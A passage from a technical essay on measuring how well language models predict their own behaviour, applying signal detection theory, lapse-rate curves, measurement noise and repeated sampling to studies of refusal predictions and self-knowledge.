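where z is the inverse of Φ, so that z(0.9) is 1.28. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, explain the assumptions behind these formulas. Each condition produces internal readings that follow a normal distribution, and the two distributions have the same spread. Sensitivity is the distance between their means in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the observer's threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a negative value means that the observer says yes readily.

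The noisy reporter and the coin-flipping reporter both have a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, so both have a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. The two biased reporters both have a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 20%. Since z(1) is infinite, researchers usually add half a case to each count and one case to each total. With 500 cases on each side of the boundary, this gives both biased reporters a d′ of about 3.9 and a c of about −1.1. Together, d′ and c can show that a reporter favours one answer, but they can't distinguish errors clustered near the boundary from uniform noise, or a shifted threshold from a constant lean towards one answer.

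Error patterns also show why a model can have higher sensitivity but lower accuracy than another. In the refusal study, Gondil found that Llama 3.1 405B had higher sensitivity (d′) than GPT-5.2 but predicted correctly less often (80.0% against 88.9%), because it was heavily biased towards predicting refusal.

Detecting clustering requires calculating d′ separately at different distances. The noisy reporter's d′ is 0.78 within a distance of 1 and 3.56 beyond it, while the coin-flipping reporter's is 2.56 in both ranges. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, similarly recommend that experiments on people that vary the difficulty apply measures based on signal detection separately at each level, because these measures assume that all the cases are about equally difficult.

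*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied the two measures to refusals themselves. The study gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. A hit was a refusal of an unsafe request, and a false alarm was a refusal of a safe one. The average criterion was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and the difference was in the same direction for all 13 models. At a d′ of 2.4, which is typical of the results, that difference would raise refusals from 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% for safe ones. Changes in d′ were smaller and less consistent. There is less evidence for the three frontier models, which responded to only 28 to 30 requests each.

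A system prompt can therefore move the refusal boundary, much as instructions moved the abstention boundary. If a model's predictions about its own refusals do not move by the same amount, a previously unbiased model will show a shifted-threshold pattern. However, the pooled rates do not show whether the extra refusals were mainly for requests close to the models' threshold or for requests of every kind.

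### When the assumptions of signal detection fail

The assumption of equal spread is a weak point. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested it by asking three small models factual questions at seven temperatures, in 168,000 trials. The internal reading was the log-probability of the model's answer, adjusted for length, and the test compared readings for right and wrong answers. Equal spread would give a standard plot of the data a slope of 1. The slope was below 1 in every condition, and at temperature 1 it was 0.63 and 0.57 for the two models with instruction training. Readings for right answers therefore varied much more than readings for wrong ones.

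When the spreads differ, moving the threshold changes d′ even if the observer is no better at distinguishing the conditions. Suppose that readings have a standard deviation of 1 for wrong answers and 1.67 for right answers, and that the means are 2 apart. The formula gives a d′ of 1.2 with the threshold at the mean for wrong answers and 2.0 with it at the mean for right answers. This could explain some of the small differences in d′ that Gupta and Tanwisuth found. Prompts that stressed answering produced the highest criterion and a higher d′ than two of the other kinds of prompt, as expected if unsafe requests vary more than safe ones.

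Cacioli also tested whether raising the temperature moves only a model's criterion. It moved the criterion, but it also made log-probability better at separating right answers from wrong ones and made the answers less accurate. On one question set, the accuracy of the model without instruction training fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. This happens because temperature changes which answers the model gives, and therefore which cases fall on each side of the correctness boundary. Researchers who want to vary only a model's threshold therefore need another method.

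A model's reports about whether its answers are right should become less accurate near the choice boundary, even if its self-knowledge is perfect. If the model picks between two answers at random, it is right only by luck, and it cannot tell from observing itself which picks were right.

Maniscalco and Lau (2012) proposed meta-d′ in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*. Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal observer would need on the original task for its confidence ratings to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the actual observer's ratings do. Fleming and Lau divide meta-d′ by the actual d′ and call the result metacognitive efficiency. At an efficiency of 0.7, the ratings draw on only 70% of the evidence available for the answers. A low efficiency could mean that the observer's standard for "confident" drifts from case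 to case, or that extra noise enters between the answer and the rating, but the cause can't be determined from the value alone.

AUROC scores for correctness are not adjusted in this way, and Fleming and Lau point out that they depend on how well the observer does the task. The low scores Kumaran found for verbal confidence on SimpleQA may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of the questions.

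### Fitting a curve with lapse rates

Dividing cases into "near" and "far" throws away information. A psychometric curve avoids this by describing how the probability of a response changes with distance. One version that fits the reporter model is

P(yes | x) = γ + (1 − γ − δ) · Φ((x + b) / σ)

Here γ is the rate of yes reports far below the boundary and δ is the rate of no reports far above it. Psychologists call these lapse rates because they usually attribute such errors to blinks and lost attention. Coin flips raise γ and δ equally, to λ/2 each, while a constant lean towards yes raises only γ. With enough data, a fit would therefore distinguish the four reporters: σ = 1.25 for the noisy one, γ = δ = 0.1 for the coin flipper, b = 1 for the shifted threshold, and γ = 0.2 for the constant lean. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* uses a curve of this form and includes the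 lapse rates only where they improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters.

Leaving the lapse rates out can badly distort the other estimates. In *The psychometric function I*, Wichmann and Hill give an example in which an observer tries to detect a visual stimulus at six intensities, with 50 trials at each. The observer makes no errors at the highest intensity until the last trial, then blinks and guesses wrong. If the curve has no lapse rate, this one error cuts its fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. An error is nearly impossible under the original curve at that intensity, and the fit can accommodate it only by making the whole curve shallower. When Wichmann and Hill let the lapse rate vary between 0 and 0.06, the slope was 1.062.

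A shallow slope corresponds to a large σ, so leaving out lapses would make an accurate self-reporter with an occasional random slip look like one with a wide zone of confusion around the boundary. In Wichmann and Hill's simulations, this bias stayed the same size as the number of trials grew, even though the estimates became more precise. Letting the lapse rate vary removed nearly all the bias with 480 trials or more, but 120 trials were too few for reliable estimates under some of their designs.

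Wichmann and Hill's advice does not fully carry over. They found that the lapse rate is hard to estimate, which did not worry them because they cared only about the threshold and the slope. Anyone testing whether wrong self-reports are uniform noise needs the lapse rate itself. Their upper limit of 0.06 on the lapse rate would also exclude the coin-flipping reporter, whose lapse rate is 0.1, regardless of the data. Estimating lapse rates well requires many cases far from the boundary, because errors there are rare. A reporter with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 such cases.

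The distant cases also have to be far enough from the boundary that the curve has levelled off. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts only the errors that remain there as lapses, since errors on the easiest cases in an experiment may simply mean that none of the cases were easy. If the cases ran only from −1 to 1, the noisy reporter would still be wrong 21% of the time at either end, and this could be mistaken for a high lapse rate. Errors can also resemble lapses for reasons unrelated to attention. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, which includes data from rats, traces some apparent lapses to the influence of earlier trials. Earlier questions in a conversation might affect a language model in a similar way, so it is safer to ask each question in a new conversation.

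*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a real example of a shifted curve. In 100,000 trials, Gemma 3 12B compared two populations, and the signed distance was the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. The midpoint of the fitted curve was at 0.313 rather than zero, so the model chose one answer option half the time only when its population was about 24% larger than the other's. The curve had a midpoint and a slope but no lapse rates, so a constant tendency to choose the other option would also have moved the midpoint.

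The reporter model also predicts a pattern in confidence known as the folded X. If confidence depends on how far the noisy reading is from zero, it should rise with distance from the boundary when the report is right and fall when the report is wrong.

### Noise in the distance measure

So far the distances have been exact, but real measures are noisy, and noise in the distance affects the results differently from noise in the reports. Hutcheon, Chiolero and Hanley (2010), in *Random measurement error and regression dilution bias*, illustrate this with four imaginary patients whose heart measurements rise by exactly one unit for every unit of blood pressure. When they add random errors of 10 units to the blood pressures, the fitted slope falls from 1.00 to 0.71, and with errors of 20 units it falls to 0.38. The errors spread the points out horizontally but not vertically, so the best line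 through them is flatter. Adding the same errors to the heart measurements makes the slope less certain but does not flatten it. The flattening also occurs when the outcome is a yes or no, such as whether a report is wrong.

The effect on an error profile is severe. Take the noisy reporter with σ = 1.25, and suppose that each measured distance equals the true distance plus a normal error with standard deviation τ. Suppose also that the experimenter knows from a separate source which side of the boundary each case is on. At a measured distance of zero, the error rate is no longer 50% but approximately

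(1/π) · arctan(σ / τ)

as long as τ is small compared with the range of the cases. The figures below allow for the full range from −5 to 5. Reliability is the variance of the true distances divided by the variance of the measured ones.

| Measurement noise τ | Reliability | Error rate at measured distance 0 | Error rate at measured distance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | below 0.01% |
| 1.25 | 0.84 | 25% | 0.5% |
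| 2.5 | 0.57 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 11% | 10% |

The reporter is the same in every row and is wrong 10% of the time overall. By the last row, its errors look like uniform noise. Even a reliability of 0.84, which many researchers would find acceptable, halves the peak. A flat error profile is therefore weak evidence against clustering unless the researchers show their distance measure is reliable.

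Hutcheon and colleagues warn that a larger sample only makes such estimates "more precisely wrong". In the last row of the table, an experimenter would need roughly 9,000 cases at each of the two distances to have a good chance of detecting any difference between them, and would then conclude that the clustering was slight. Measuring each case repeatedly works better. If the errors are independent, averaging 16 measurements per case reduces τ from 5 to 1.25. Repetition does not remove a constant error. If every measured distance is too high by 1, the errors of an unbiased reporter will centre on 1 instead of zero. Separate information about which side of the boundary each case is on will reveal the mistake, since the target condition will also start to hold at a measured distance of 1.

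If an experimenter uses one noisy measurement both to place each case and to decide whether the report was right, errors can appear to cluster near the boundary even when every report is correct. Close to the boundary, the measurement will often put a case on the wrong side, and the experimenter will count a correct report as an error. Away from the ends of the range, the apparent error rate at measured distance m is Φ(−|m| / τ). With τ = 1.25, this is the same profile that the noisy reporter produces. Researchers should therefore use one set of observations to decide which side of the boundary a case is on and another to measure how far away it is.

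### Counting errors and measuring widths

The number of errors at each distance depends on how many cases are there, so researchers should compare error rates. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases lie within a distance of 1. The coin-flipping reporter would make about 90 errors there and about 10 elsewhere, which looks like clustering if one only counts errors. Counting errors can also hide real clustering. With only 20 cases in that range and 980 spread evenly beyond it, the noisy reporter would make about 7 errors close to the boundary and 37 further away.

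Comparisons between models have the same problem, because total accuracy depends on the mix of cases as well as on the reporter, and the mix depends partly on the model's own behaviour. In the refusal study, GPT-5.2's overall accuracy is lower partly because it had 75 requests near the boundary, compared with 32 to 38 for the Claude models.

Even when error rates are known, the width of the zone in which errors are common depends on the scale used to measure distance. For the noisy reporter, the error rate is above 10% up to a distance of 1.6. Suppose that x is the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No". At temperature 1, and if no other token matters, a difference of 1.6 corresponds to an 83% probability of "Yes", and a difference of 5, the most distant case, to just over 99%. The zone then covers 32% of the way from the boundary to the most distant case on the logit scale and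 67% on the probability scale, even though both scales put the cases in the same order.

A claim that a model has a wide margin for error therefore needs a reason for preferring one scale over the other. Goldstein and Waxman's formula, for instance, uses the same distance d for every case, but a distance that is constant in logits varies in probabilities. Researchers who trust only the order of their cases can instead report the share of cases inside the zone, which is 32% on either scale but would change with a different set of questions.

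## Repeating the question and counting the answers

The most direct way to find out how settled a model's behaviour is on a given case is to run it many times and count the outcomes. The share of runs that give the same result is the case's sampling consistency. Counting requires no access to logits or activations, so it works with closed commercial models. It also works for behaviour that no single token decides, such as refusing a request.

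### From a count to a signed distance

Suppose a self-report is about whether a model would refuse a certain request. The experimenter fixes the system prompt, the wording and the temperature, then sends the request n times, each time in a new conversation. A person or another model labels every response as a refusal or not. If k of the n responses are refusals, the estimated refusal rate is p = k / n, and its log-odds give a signed distance from the refusal boundary:

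x = ln(p / (1 − p))

Seven refusals in ten runs give a distance of +0.85, three give −0.85, and five give 0.

Log-odds are a natural scale because, when one token decides between two answers and the temperature is 1, the log-odds of p equal the difference between the two logits. At any other temperature T, the difference is T times the log-odds. A refusal usually takes many tokens, so it has no single pair of logits, but the log-odds of the refusal rate still rank requests and show which side of the boundary each one is on.

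The estimate is rough when n is small. The standard error of p, its typical sampling error, is √(p(1 − p) / n), or 0.16 for ten runs at p = 0.5. If a model refuses a request half the time, about a third of ten-run experiments will produce three or fewer refusals, or seven or more. On the log-odds scale, the standard error is about 0.63, which is enough to blur an error profile. For a noisy reporter with σ = 1.25 on this scale, sampling error of that size would lower the error rate at a measured distance of zero from 50% to about 35%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

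### When every run agrees

Counting works worst for cases far from the boundary, as these figures for a two-answer question at temperature 1 show:

| Logit difference | Share p | Chance that ten runs all agree | Runs needed for a standard error of 0.5 in the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 16 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 4% | 20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 28% | 38 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 83% | about 230 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 99.7% | about 12,000 |

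Ten runs will usually all give the same answer whether the difference is 4 or 8. The estimate is then p = 1, which has infinite log-odds. A common correction adds half a run to each count, which gives ln(10.5 / 0.5), or about 3.0, in both cases. The measure has saturated, meaning it gives the same value to every case beyond a certain distance.

Getting the same answer every time is weak evidence that a case is far from the boundary. If a model refuses a request 74% of the time, the request is only about 1 logit from the boundary, yet ten repetitions will all produce refusals about 5% of the time.

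Most counts saturate in practice. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each at temperature 0.7. It answered 963 of them correctly every time, 729 wrongly every time, and the other 308 with mixed results. The counts show which side of the correctness boundary nearly every question is on, but 85% of the questions score either zero or ten, and the counts can't show which questions within each of those two groups are closer to the boundary.

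Saturation is less of a problem for detecting whether errors cluster near the boundary, because counting is most accurate for contested cases. An experimenter can run every case ten times, use most of the remaining runs on the cases with mixed results, and place those cases using only the new runs. Saturation is more of a problem for testing whether errors keep getting rarer far from the boundary or level off at a lapse rate, because cases at distances of 2 and 8 often end up in the same group.

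Raising the temperature delays saturation. At temperature 4, a logit difference of 8 produces mixed answers as often as a difference of 2 does at temperature 1. But over a long response, a high temperature can change the behaviour itself. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found that four small models complied with harmful requests least often at temperature 1, and suggested that their answers may have become less coherent.

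### What changes from run to run

A refusal rate depends on what the experimenter allows to vary. The random choice of tokens is the obvious source of variation, but results can also change with the hardware, the labelling, the wording and, in multiple-choice questions, the order of the options.

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a large Qwen model at temperature zero, which produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs gave the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The variation comes from rounding: computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total, and that order depends on how many other requests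 the server is handling. With software that fixes the order, all 1,000 texts were the same. Rounding can change the chosen token only if the top two logits are almost equal, so variation at temperature zero is a sign of a close choice somewhere in the text, though not necessarily one that affects the target.

Labelling the responses also adds noise. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to the four models, five times at each of four temperatures, and had Claude 3.5 Haiku label each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The five labels disagreed for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature zero, depending on the model, and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Some of this disagreement came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave the same response all five times to 154 requests, but the judge's labels were inconsistent for 9 of them. Mislabelling limits the distances that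 counting can measure, however many runs there are. If a judge mislabels 2% of responses, a request that the model always refuses will seem to have a refusal rate of 98%, which is a distance of 3.9.

Rewording a question often changes the answer more than repeating it does. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and took five samples per wording at temperature 0.7. On the TruthfulQA question set, two answers from Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Rewording produced more disagreement than repetition in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set.

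These figures are enough to divide up the variation. Suppose that each wording f of a question has its own success rate, p_f, and that p̄ is the average over wordings. Two answers to the same wording differ with probability 2p_f(1 − p_f), and two answers to independently chosen wordings differ with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄). The gap depends only on how much the success rates vary:

2p̄(1 − p̄) − mean of 2p_f(1 − p_f) = 2 · Var(p_f)

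For Qwen3 8B, the gap is 10.6 points out of 17.2, so wording accounts for about 60% of the variation and repetition of the same wording accounts for the other 40%.

Averaging over wordings can hide this difference. A model might refuse five wordings of a request every time and answer five others every time. Its overall refusal rate would be 50%, the same as if it refused every wording half the time. But in the first case none of the wordings is near the boundary, so a model with good self-knowledge should easily predict its response to each.

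*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures variation from sampling with ten random seeds on a single wording, and variation from wording with 30 wordings at temperature zero. If a model gives fewer than two valid responses to a question, the paper treats the variation as undefined rather than zero, because otherwise a model that refused to answer would seem perfectly consistent. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) describes cases where models repeat an answer in over 80% of samples but don't consistently support it when answering related questions, so a model's knowledge can be fragile even when its answers are highly consistent across samples.

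On multiple-choice questions, a model that always picks A looks consistent if the options stay in the same order, but its answer changes each time they rotate. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 versions of open models on 12 question sets, using every rotation of the options. They measured each model's flip rate, the share of questions on which its chosen answer changed with the order, and its positional skew, how unevenly its answers to those questions were spread over the letters. A standard score for letter bias is exactly the product of the two. Two models can therefore have the same score even if one changes its answers often and slightly prefers A, while the other changes them rarely and strongly prefers A.

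The flips occurred mostly on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. The gap between those probabilities distinguished questions that flipped from those that did not with a median AUROC of 0.85. Reordering the options can therefore reveal cases close to the choice boundary that repetition in a fixed order would miss. Combining several orders makes answers more stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. When Ok and colleagues combined each order with its reverse, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while the share of questions with a stable wrong answer rose by 6.2 points.

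A model can also give the same wrong answer every time a question is repeated. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, in every replication. High agreement shows that a case is far from the choice boundary, but not which side of the correctness boundary it is on.

How the runs should vary depends on the self-report. If a model predicts its response to one exact prompt, the distance should be measured from repeated runs of that prompt. If it predicts how it would respond however a user phrased the request, the runs should cover many wordings. Experimenters should shuffle the answer options when measuring distance only if they also shuffle them when testing the prediction.

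### Errors that perfect self-knowledge cannot prevent

Suppose that a model knows its refusal rate p exactly and has to predict whether it will refuse on the next run. If it predicts a refusal, it is wrong with probability 1 − p. If it predicts an answer, it is wrong with probability p. Its lowest possible error rate is therefore

min(p, 1 − p) = 1 / (1 + e^|x|)

where x is the log-odds of p. This error floor is 50% at the boundary, 27% at a distance of 1, 12% at 2 and 1.8% at 4.

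The floor has almost exactly the shape of error clustering. It stays within a percentage point of Φ(−|x| / 1.7), the error rate of the noisy reporter with σ = 1.7. So if an experimenter scores predictions against single runs, a model with perfect self-knowledge but variable behaviour looks the same as a model with fixed behaviour and a noisy view of its own state. Clustered errors in such an experiment are evidence of limited self-knowledge only if they exceed the floor.

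Even an error rate above the floor does not always mean that a model has misjudged itself. A model might predict its behaviour by simulating one run and reporting the result. If it refuses with probability p, it would also predict a refusal with probability p, and the prediction would be wrong with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.9, the error rate is 18% even though the simulation is perfectly faithful, while the floor is 10%.

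To see how much a given error rate reveals, let m be the floor and q the probability that the model predicts its less common response. The error rate is then

m + q(1 − 2m)

An experimenter who wants to estimate q learns least at the boundary, because when m is 0.5, the error rate is 50% whatever the model predicts.

Another approach is to ask the model what it would *usually* do and compare its answer with the majority of many runs. A model that knows p exactly then makes no errors, but the majority is hard to establish near the boundary. If a model refuses 55% of the time, it takes about 270 runs to have a 95% chance that most are refusals. In Larsen's data for Llama 3.1 8B, a single response had the same label as the majority of all 20 runs only 92.5% of the time, so a perfect report of the model's usual response would look wrong in 7.5% of single-run tests.

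### Refusal predictions against the floor

Gondil's study of refusal predictions can now be compared with this floor. The 300 requests covered ten topics, and Gondil grouped them by how often each model refused them:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 0–20% refused | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| Accuracy, 20–40% refused | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
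| Accuracy, 60–80% refused | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy, 80–100% refused | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.51 | 3.25 | 2.40 | 3.29 |
| Criterion | −0.42 | +0.33 | +0.18 | −0.86 |
| Calibration error | 0.048 | 0.017 | 0.095 | 0.216 |

Sonnet 4's negative criterion reflects that it predicted refusal too often. In 60 of its 63 errors, it predicted a refusal and then answered. Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Gondil's figures imply that Sonnet 4.5 was wrong 1.7% of the time at the highest of five confidence levels and about 20% of the time at the others. For GPT-5.2, the corresponding rates were 10% and 17%, so its confidence was much less useful for predicting errors.

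The checks below are inferences from Gondil's published figures. Since a model normally responded once to each of a request's three wordings, a reporter that gives one answer per request can be right at most 67% of the time in the two middle bands. GPT-5.2 had 75 requests in these bands, so the best single answers would produce 75 errors, and its accuracy implies that it made between 70 and 77. GPT-5.2 did about as well as a reporter that knew its usual response to every request, although it could also have misjudged some requests and offset those errors by correctly predicting its responses to individual wordings.

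The Claude models scored 75% to 79% in the middle bands. These scores are above 67%, so the models must have predicted some of the differences between wordings. Llama scored 56% in one band, well below 67%, but it had only 18 requests in the two bands combined.

The requests in the middle bands may not be close to the boundary. Suppose that every request had a true refusal rate of either 4% or 96%. Three tries would still produce mixed results for about 35 of the 300 requests, and the Claude models had between 32 and 38. Each of these requests would also produce an error if the model predicted its usual response, because Gondil used the same responses to sort the requests and to score the predictions. Mixed results could also come from wordings that are firmly on opposite sides of the boundary, which would help explain how the Claude models exceeded 67%. The paper has only one response per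 wording and doesn't report a sampling temperature, so we can't separate these explanations.

Three tries also cannot produce a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. Larsen ran each request 20 times, and for 7.9% of requests, most of them about copyrighted text, the most common label covered only 40% to 60% of the responses. This measure is not quite the same, because Larsen used three labels and pooled four temperatures, but the result suggests that contested requests are easier to find with more runs.

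Sonnet 4.5's 50% refusal rate on the explosives question, the one exception in Gondil's data, may come from only two responses, one of them a refusal. Gondil reports 3,754 datapoints in total, but the numbers given for each model add up to 3,770. If some of the 16 missing responses were unusable, one of them could have been among the three responses to the explosives question.

The misleading harm labels also shaped the dataset. Gondil labelled a third of the requests "borderline", but the models almost never refused them, so much of the dataset was far from the boundary it was meant to explore. The 57% refusal rate for "likely harmful" requests is an average over requests, so it doesn't measure how close any one of them is to the boundary. A model could reach 57% by always refusing that share of the requests and always answering the rest, with none of them close to the boundary.

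Gondil also reports that sensitivity falls sharply near the boundary. For GPT-5.2, d′ drops from 1.78 in the lowest band to 0.51 in the next. The 1.78 is probably an artefact. With three tries, a refusal rate below 20% means no refusals, and the usual half-case correction turns zero hits out of zero refusals into a hit rate of 50%. Since z(0.5) is zero, d′ depends only on the false alarm rate. GPT-5.2's accuracy of 96.4% in this band implies a false alarm rate of 3.6%, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

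In the next band, d′ measures whether the model can tell which of the three wordings it will refuse. A model that knew only its usual response to each request would score about zero. The scores of 1.78 and 0.51 therefore measure different abilities, so the fall does not show that GPT-5.2 knows its usual behaviour less well near the boundary.

Llama's figures are inconsistent. Its d′ and criterion imply that it wrongly predicted a refusal for 22% of the responses in which it complied. But its accuracy in the lowest band implies a rate of 31% in that band, which should contain most of those responses. The figures for Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 pass the same check.

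The results depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. Gondil's main analysis counts partial refusals as refusals. When only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls from 88.9% to 56.8%. The question in the prompt, "Will you refuse to answer this request?", doesn't specify whether a partial answer counts as a refusal. A stronger test would define refusal in the prompt, run every wording at least 20 times, and use half of the runs to measure distance and the other half to score the predictions.

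### Predicting the rate instead of the run

The error floor does not apply to a prediction of p itself. In an early test, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second character. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a perfectly calibrated model would predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time.

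For 1,000 prompts, researchers sampled 20 times per prompt at temperature 1 and compared the spread of the model's predictions with the spread of its behaviour. On sequences of animals, the average gap for Llama 3.1 70B was 23.0 points before training and 8.7 points after the model had learned to predict itself. Training one model to predict another reduced the gap only to 21.3. The improvement was surprising because the training answers came from temperature zero, so they showed the most likely answer to each prompt but not how likely it was. The effect on Llama was weaker for other properties.

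Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate its own answer internally and then work out the property from that answer. A faithful simulation would explain the good calibration, though it would make more errors on single runs than the floor requires. They also found that models predicted their own behaviour more accurately than other models trained on that behaviour did. Llama was right about itself 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 31.8% of the time. They took this as evidence of privileged access, which is knowledge a model has of itself that does not come from its training data.

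More recent studies support that interpretation less. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would show certain behaviours in nine evaluations, including tests of whether they abandon correct answers under pressure. They also estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could achieve given the limited number of runs used to measure each rate. When models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.24 on average, and the median result was only 27% of the ceiling. Noisy measurement therefore explains little of the failure. Asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave a correlation of 0.28, so their predictions about themselves showed no additional self-knowledge.

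That result mostly concerns models without special training, and Binder and colleagues' untrained models did poorly too. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record could improve narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour the model was predicting. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve self-prediction in three families of open models. Their tests across models suggest that the gains need not come from privileged access.

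Zeng and colleagues score many predictions against repeated samples, so they can tell real mistakes from bad luck. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its code for a task would use at least one function from a list of built-in functions. Only one of five samples did. Five samples give a very rough estimate of a rate, but if 92% had been right, the chance of seeing one or fewer would have been about 1 in 5,000.

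## The gap between the scores of competing answers

Counting answers estimates how often a model would choose each option. When a single token decides the answer, anyone who can see the logits can calculate that frequency from one run. For two answers, A and B, the logit difference is

LD = z_A − z_B

where z_A and z_B are the logits of the two answer tokens. It is a signed distance from the choice boundary: positive when the model favours A, negative when it favours B, and zero at the boundary. If no other token matters, the softmax formula gives the probability of A at sampling temperature T:

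P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−LD / T))

Unlike a count, the logit difference does not saturate and has no sampling error.

### Calibration, several options and longer answers

The formula gives the probability that the model will choose A, which may differ from the probability that A is right. With a difference of 6, the model picks its preferred answer 99.8% of the time, but such answers might be right only 88% of the time. Temperature scaling corrects for this by dividing |LD| by a constant, also written T, which researchers choose so that the resulting probabilities match accuracy on a separate set of questions. In this example the constant is 3. It does not affect how the model answers. Dividing every difference by the same number leaves their signs and order unchanged, so temperature scaling cannot fix a measure that ranks cases wrongly.

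With more than two options, the natural extension is an option's lead over its strongest rival:

x_k = z_k − (the highest logit among the other options)

An option's lead is positive only if the model prefers that option. In the earlier award example, Sugeno's lead is 0.85 when he has 70% against Tanaka's 30%, and 1.82 when he has 68% against three weak rivals, so the lead ranks the two versions correctly.

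If the model samples its answers and the report is about whether it will pick Sugeno on a given run, the right measure is the log-odds of picking Sugeno rather than Sugeno's lead over the nearest rival. Suppose Sugeno has 40% and each of three rivals has 20%. Sugeno leads each rival by 0.69 in log-probability, but the log-odds of picking Sugeno are −0.41. A model that always gives its most probable answer would pick Sugeno every time, while one sampling at temperature 1 would pick someone else 60% of the time.

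There is some evidence that people also rely on the gap between the top two options to judge their confidence. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to identify noisy handwritten digits from eight possibilities and rate their confidence. They then used a neural network to simulate seven ways of computing confidence. The gap in raw evidence between the two leading digits fitted the ratings best, ahead of softmax probability and entropy.

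The log-probability of an answer with several tokens is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so long answers score lower just because they are long. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compensates for length by using the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. It also recalculates the probabilities without any restriction on the output format. Software that forces a model into a fixed format rules out some tokens at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which can make an answer look more probable than it was.

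### A noisy observer and four signatures

A model could strongly favour an answer for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* tests whether the logit difference behaves like a measure of the evidence or like a looser preference score. The paper uses statistical decision confidence, a framework from neuroscience. In *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence*, Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs define confidence as the probability that a choice is correct, given the internal evidence the observer used to make it.

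In the simplest version, the observer is the noisy reporter described earlier, without its bias. The experimenter controls the true evidence, Δ, which is positive when A is correct and negative when B is, and the observer chooses by the sign of a noisy internal reading:

d = Δ + ε

where ε is random noise. The probability of being right increases with |d|. If the logit difference always rises when d rises, it should have four signatures:

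- **Choice:** the more the evidence favours A, the more often the model picks A.
- **Signed evidence:** the average logit difference rises with the signed evidence.
- **Confidence at fixed difficulty:** among equally difficult cases, the model is right more often when |LD| is larger.
- **Folded-X:** as the evidence gets stronger, |LD| rises on correct trials and falls on errors.

A crude preference score could easily have the first two signatures, so the last two matter more.

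The folded-X is surprising at first because confidence in wrong answers falls as the evidence gets stronger. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the evidence favours A with a strength of 3. The observer errs only if the noise is below −3. Noise that extreme is rare, and noise much beyond it is rarer still, so when d crosses the boundary it almost always lands just on the other side. With weak evidence, ordinary noise is enough to cause an error and often carries d further across.

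| Strength of evidence | Error rate | Average size of d when right | Average size of d when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2% | 2.06 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.00 | 0.28 |

Hangya and colleagues prove that the pattern does not depend on normally distributed noise. But their proof assumes that a given internal reading always produces the same confidence, however difficult the case. This assumption fails if the observer can tell that a case is difficult and adjusts for it.

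A language model has no noise of this kind, because the same input gives the same logits apart from rounding. So the researchers varied irrelevant details of the input while keeping the strength of the evidence fixed.

### Three visual tasks and one from memory

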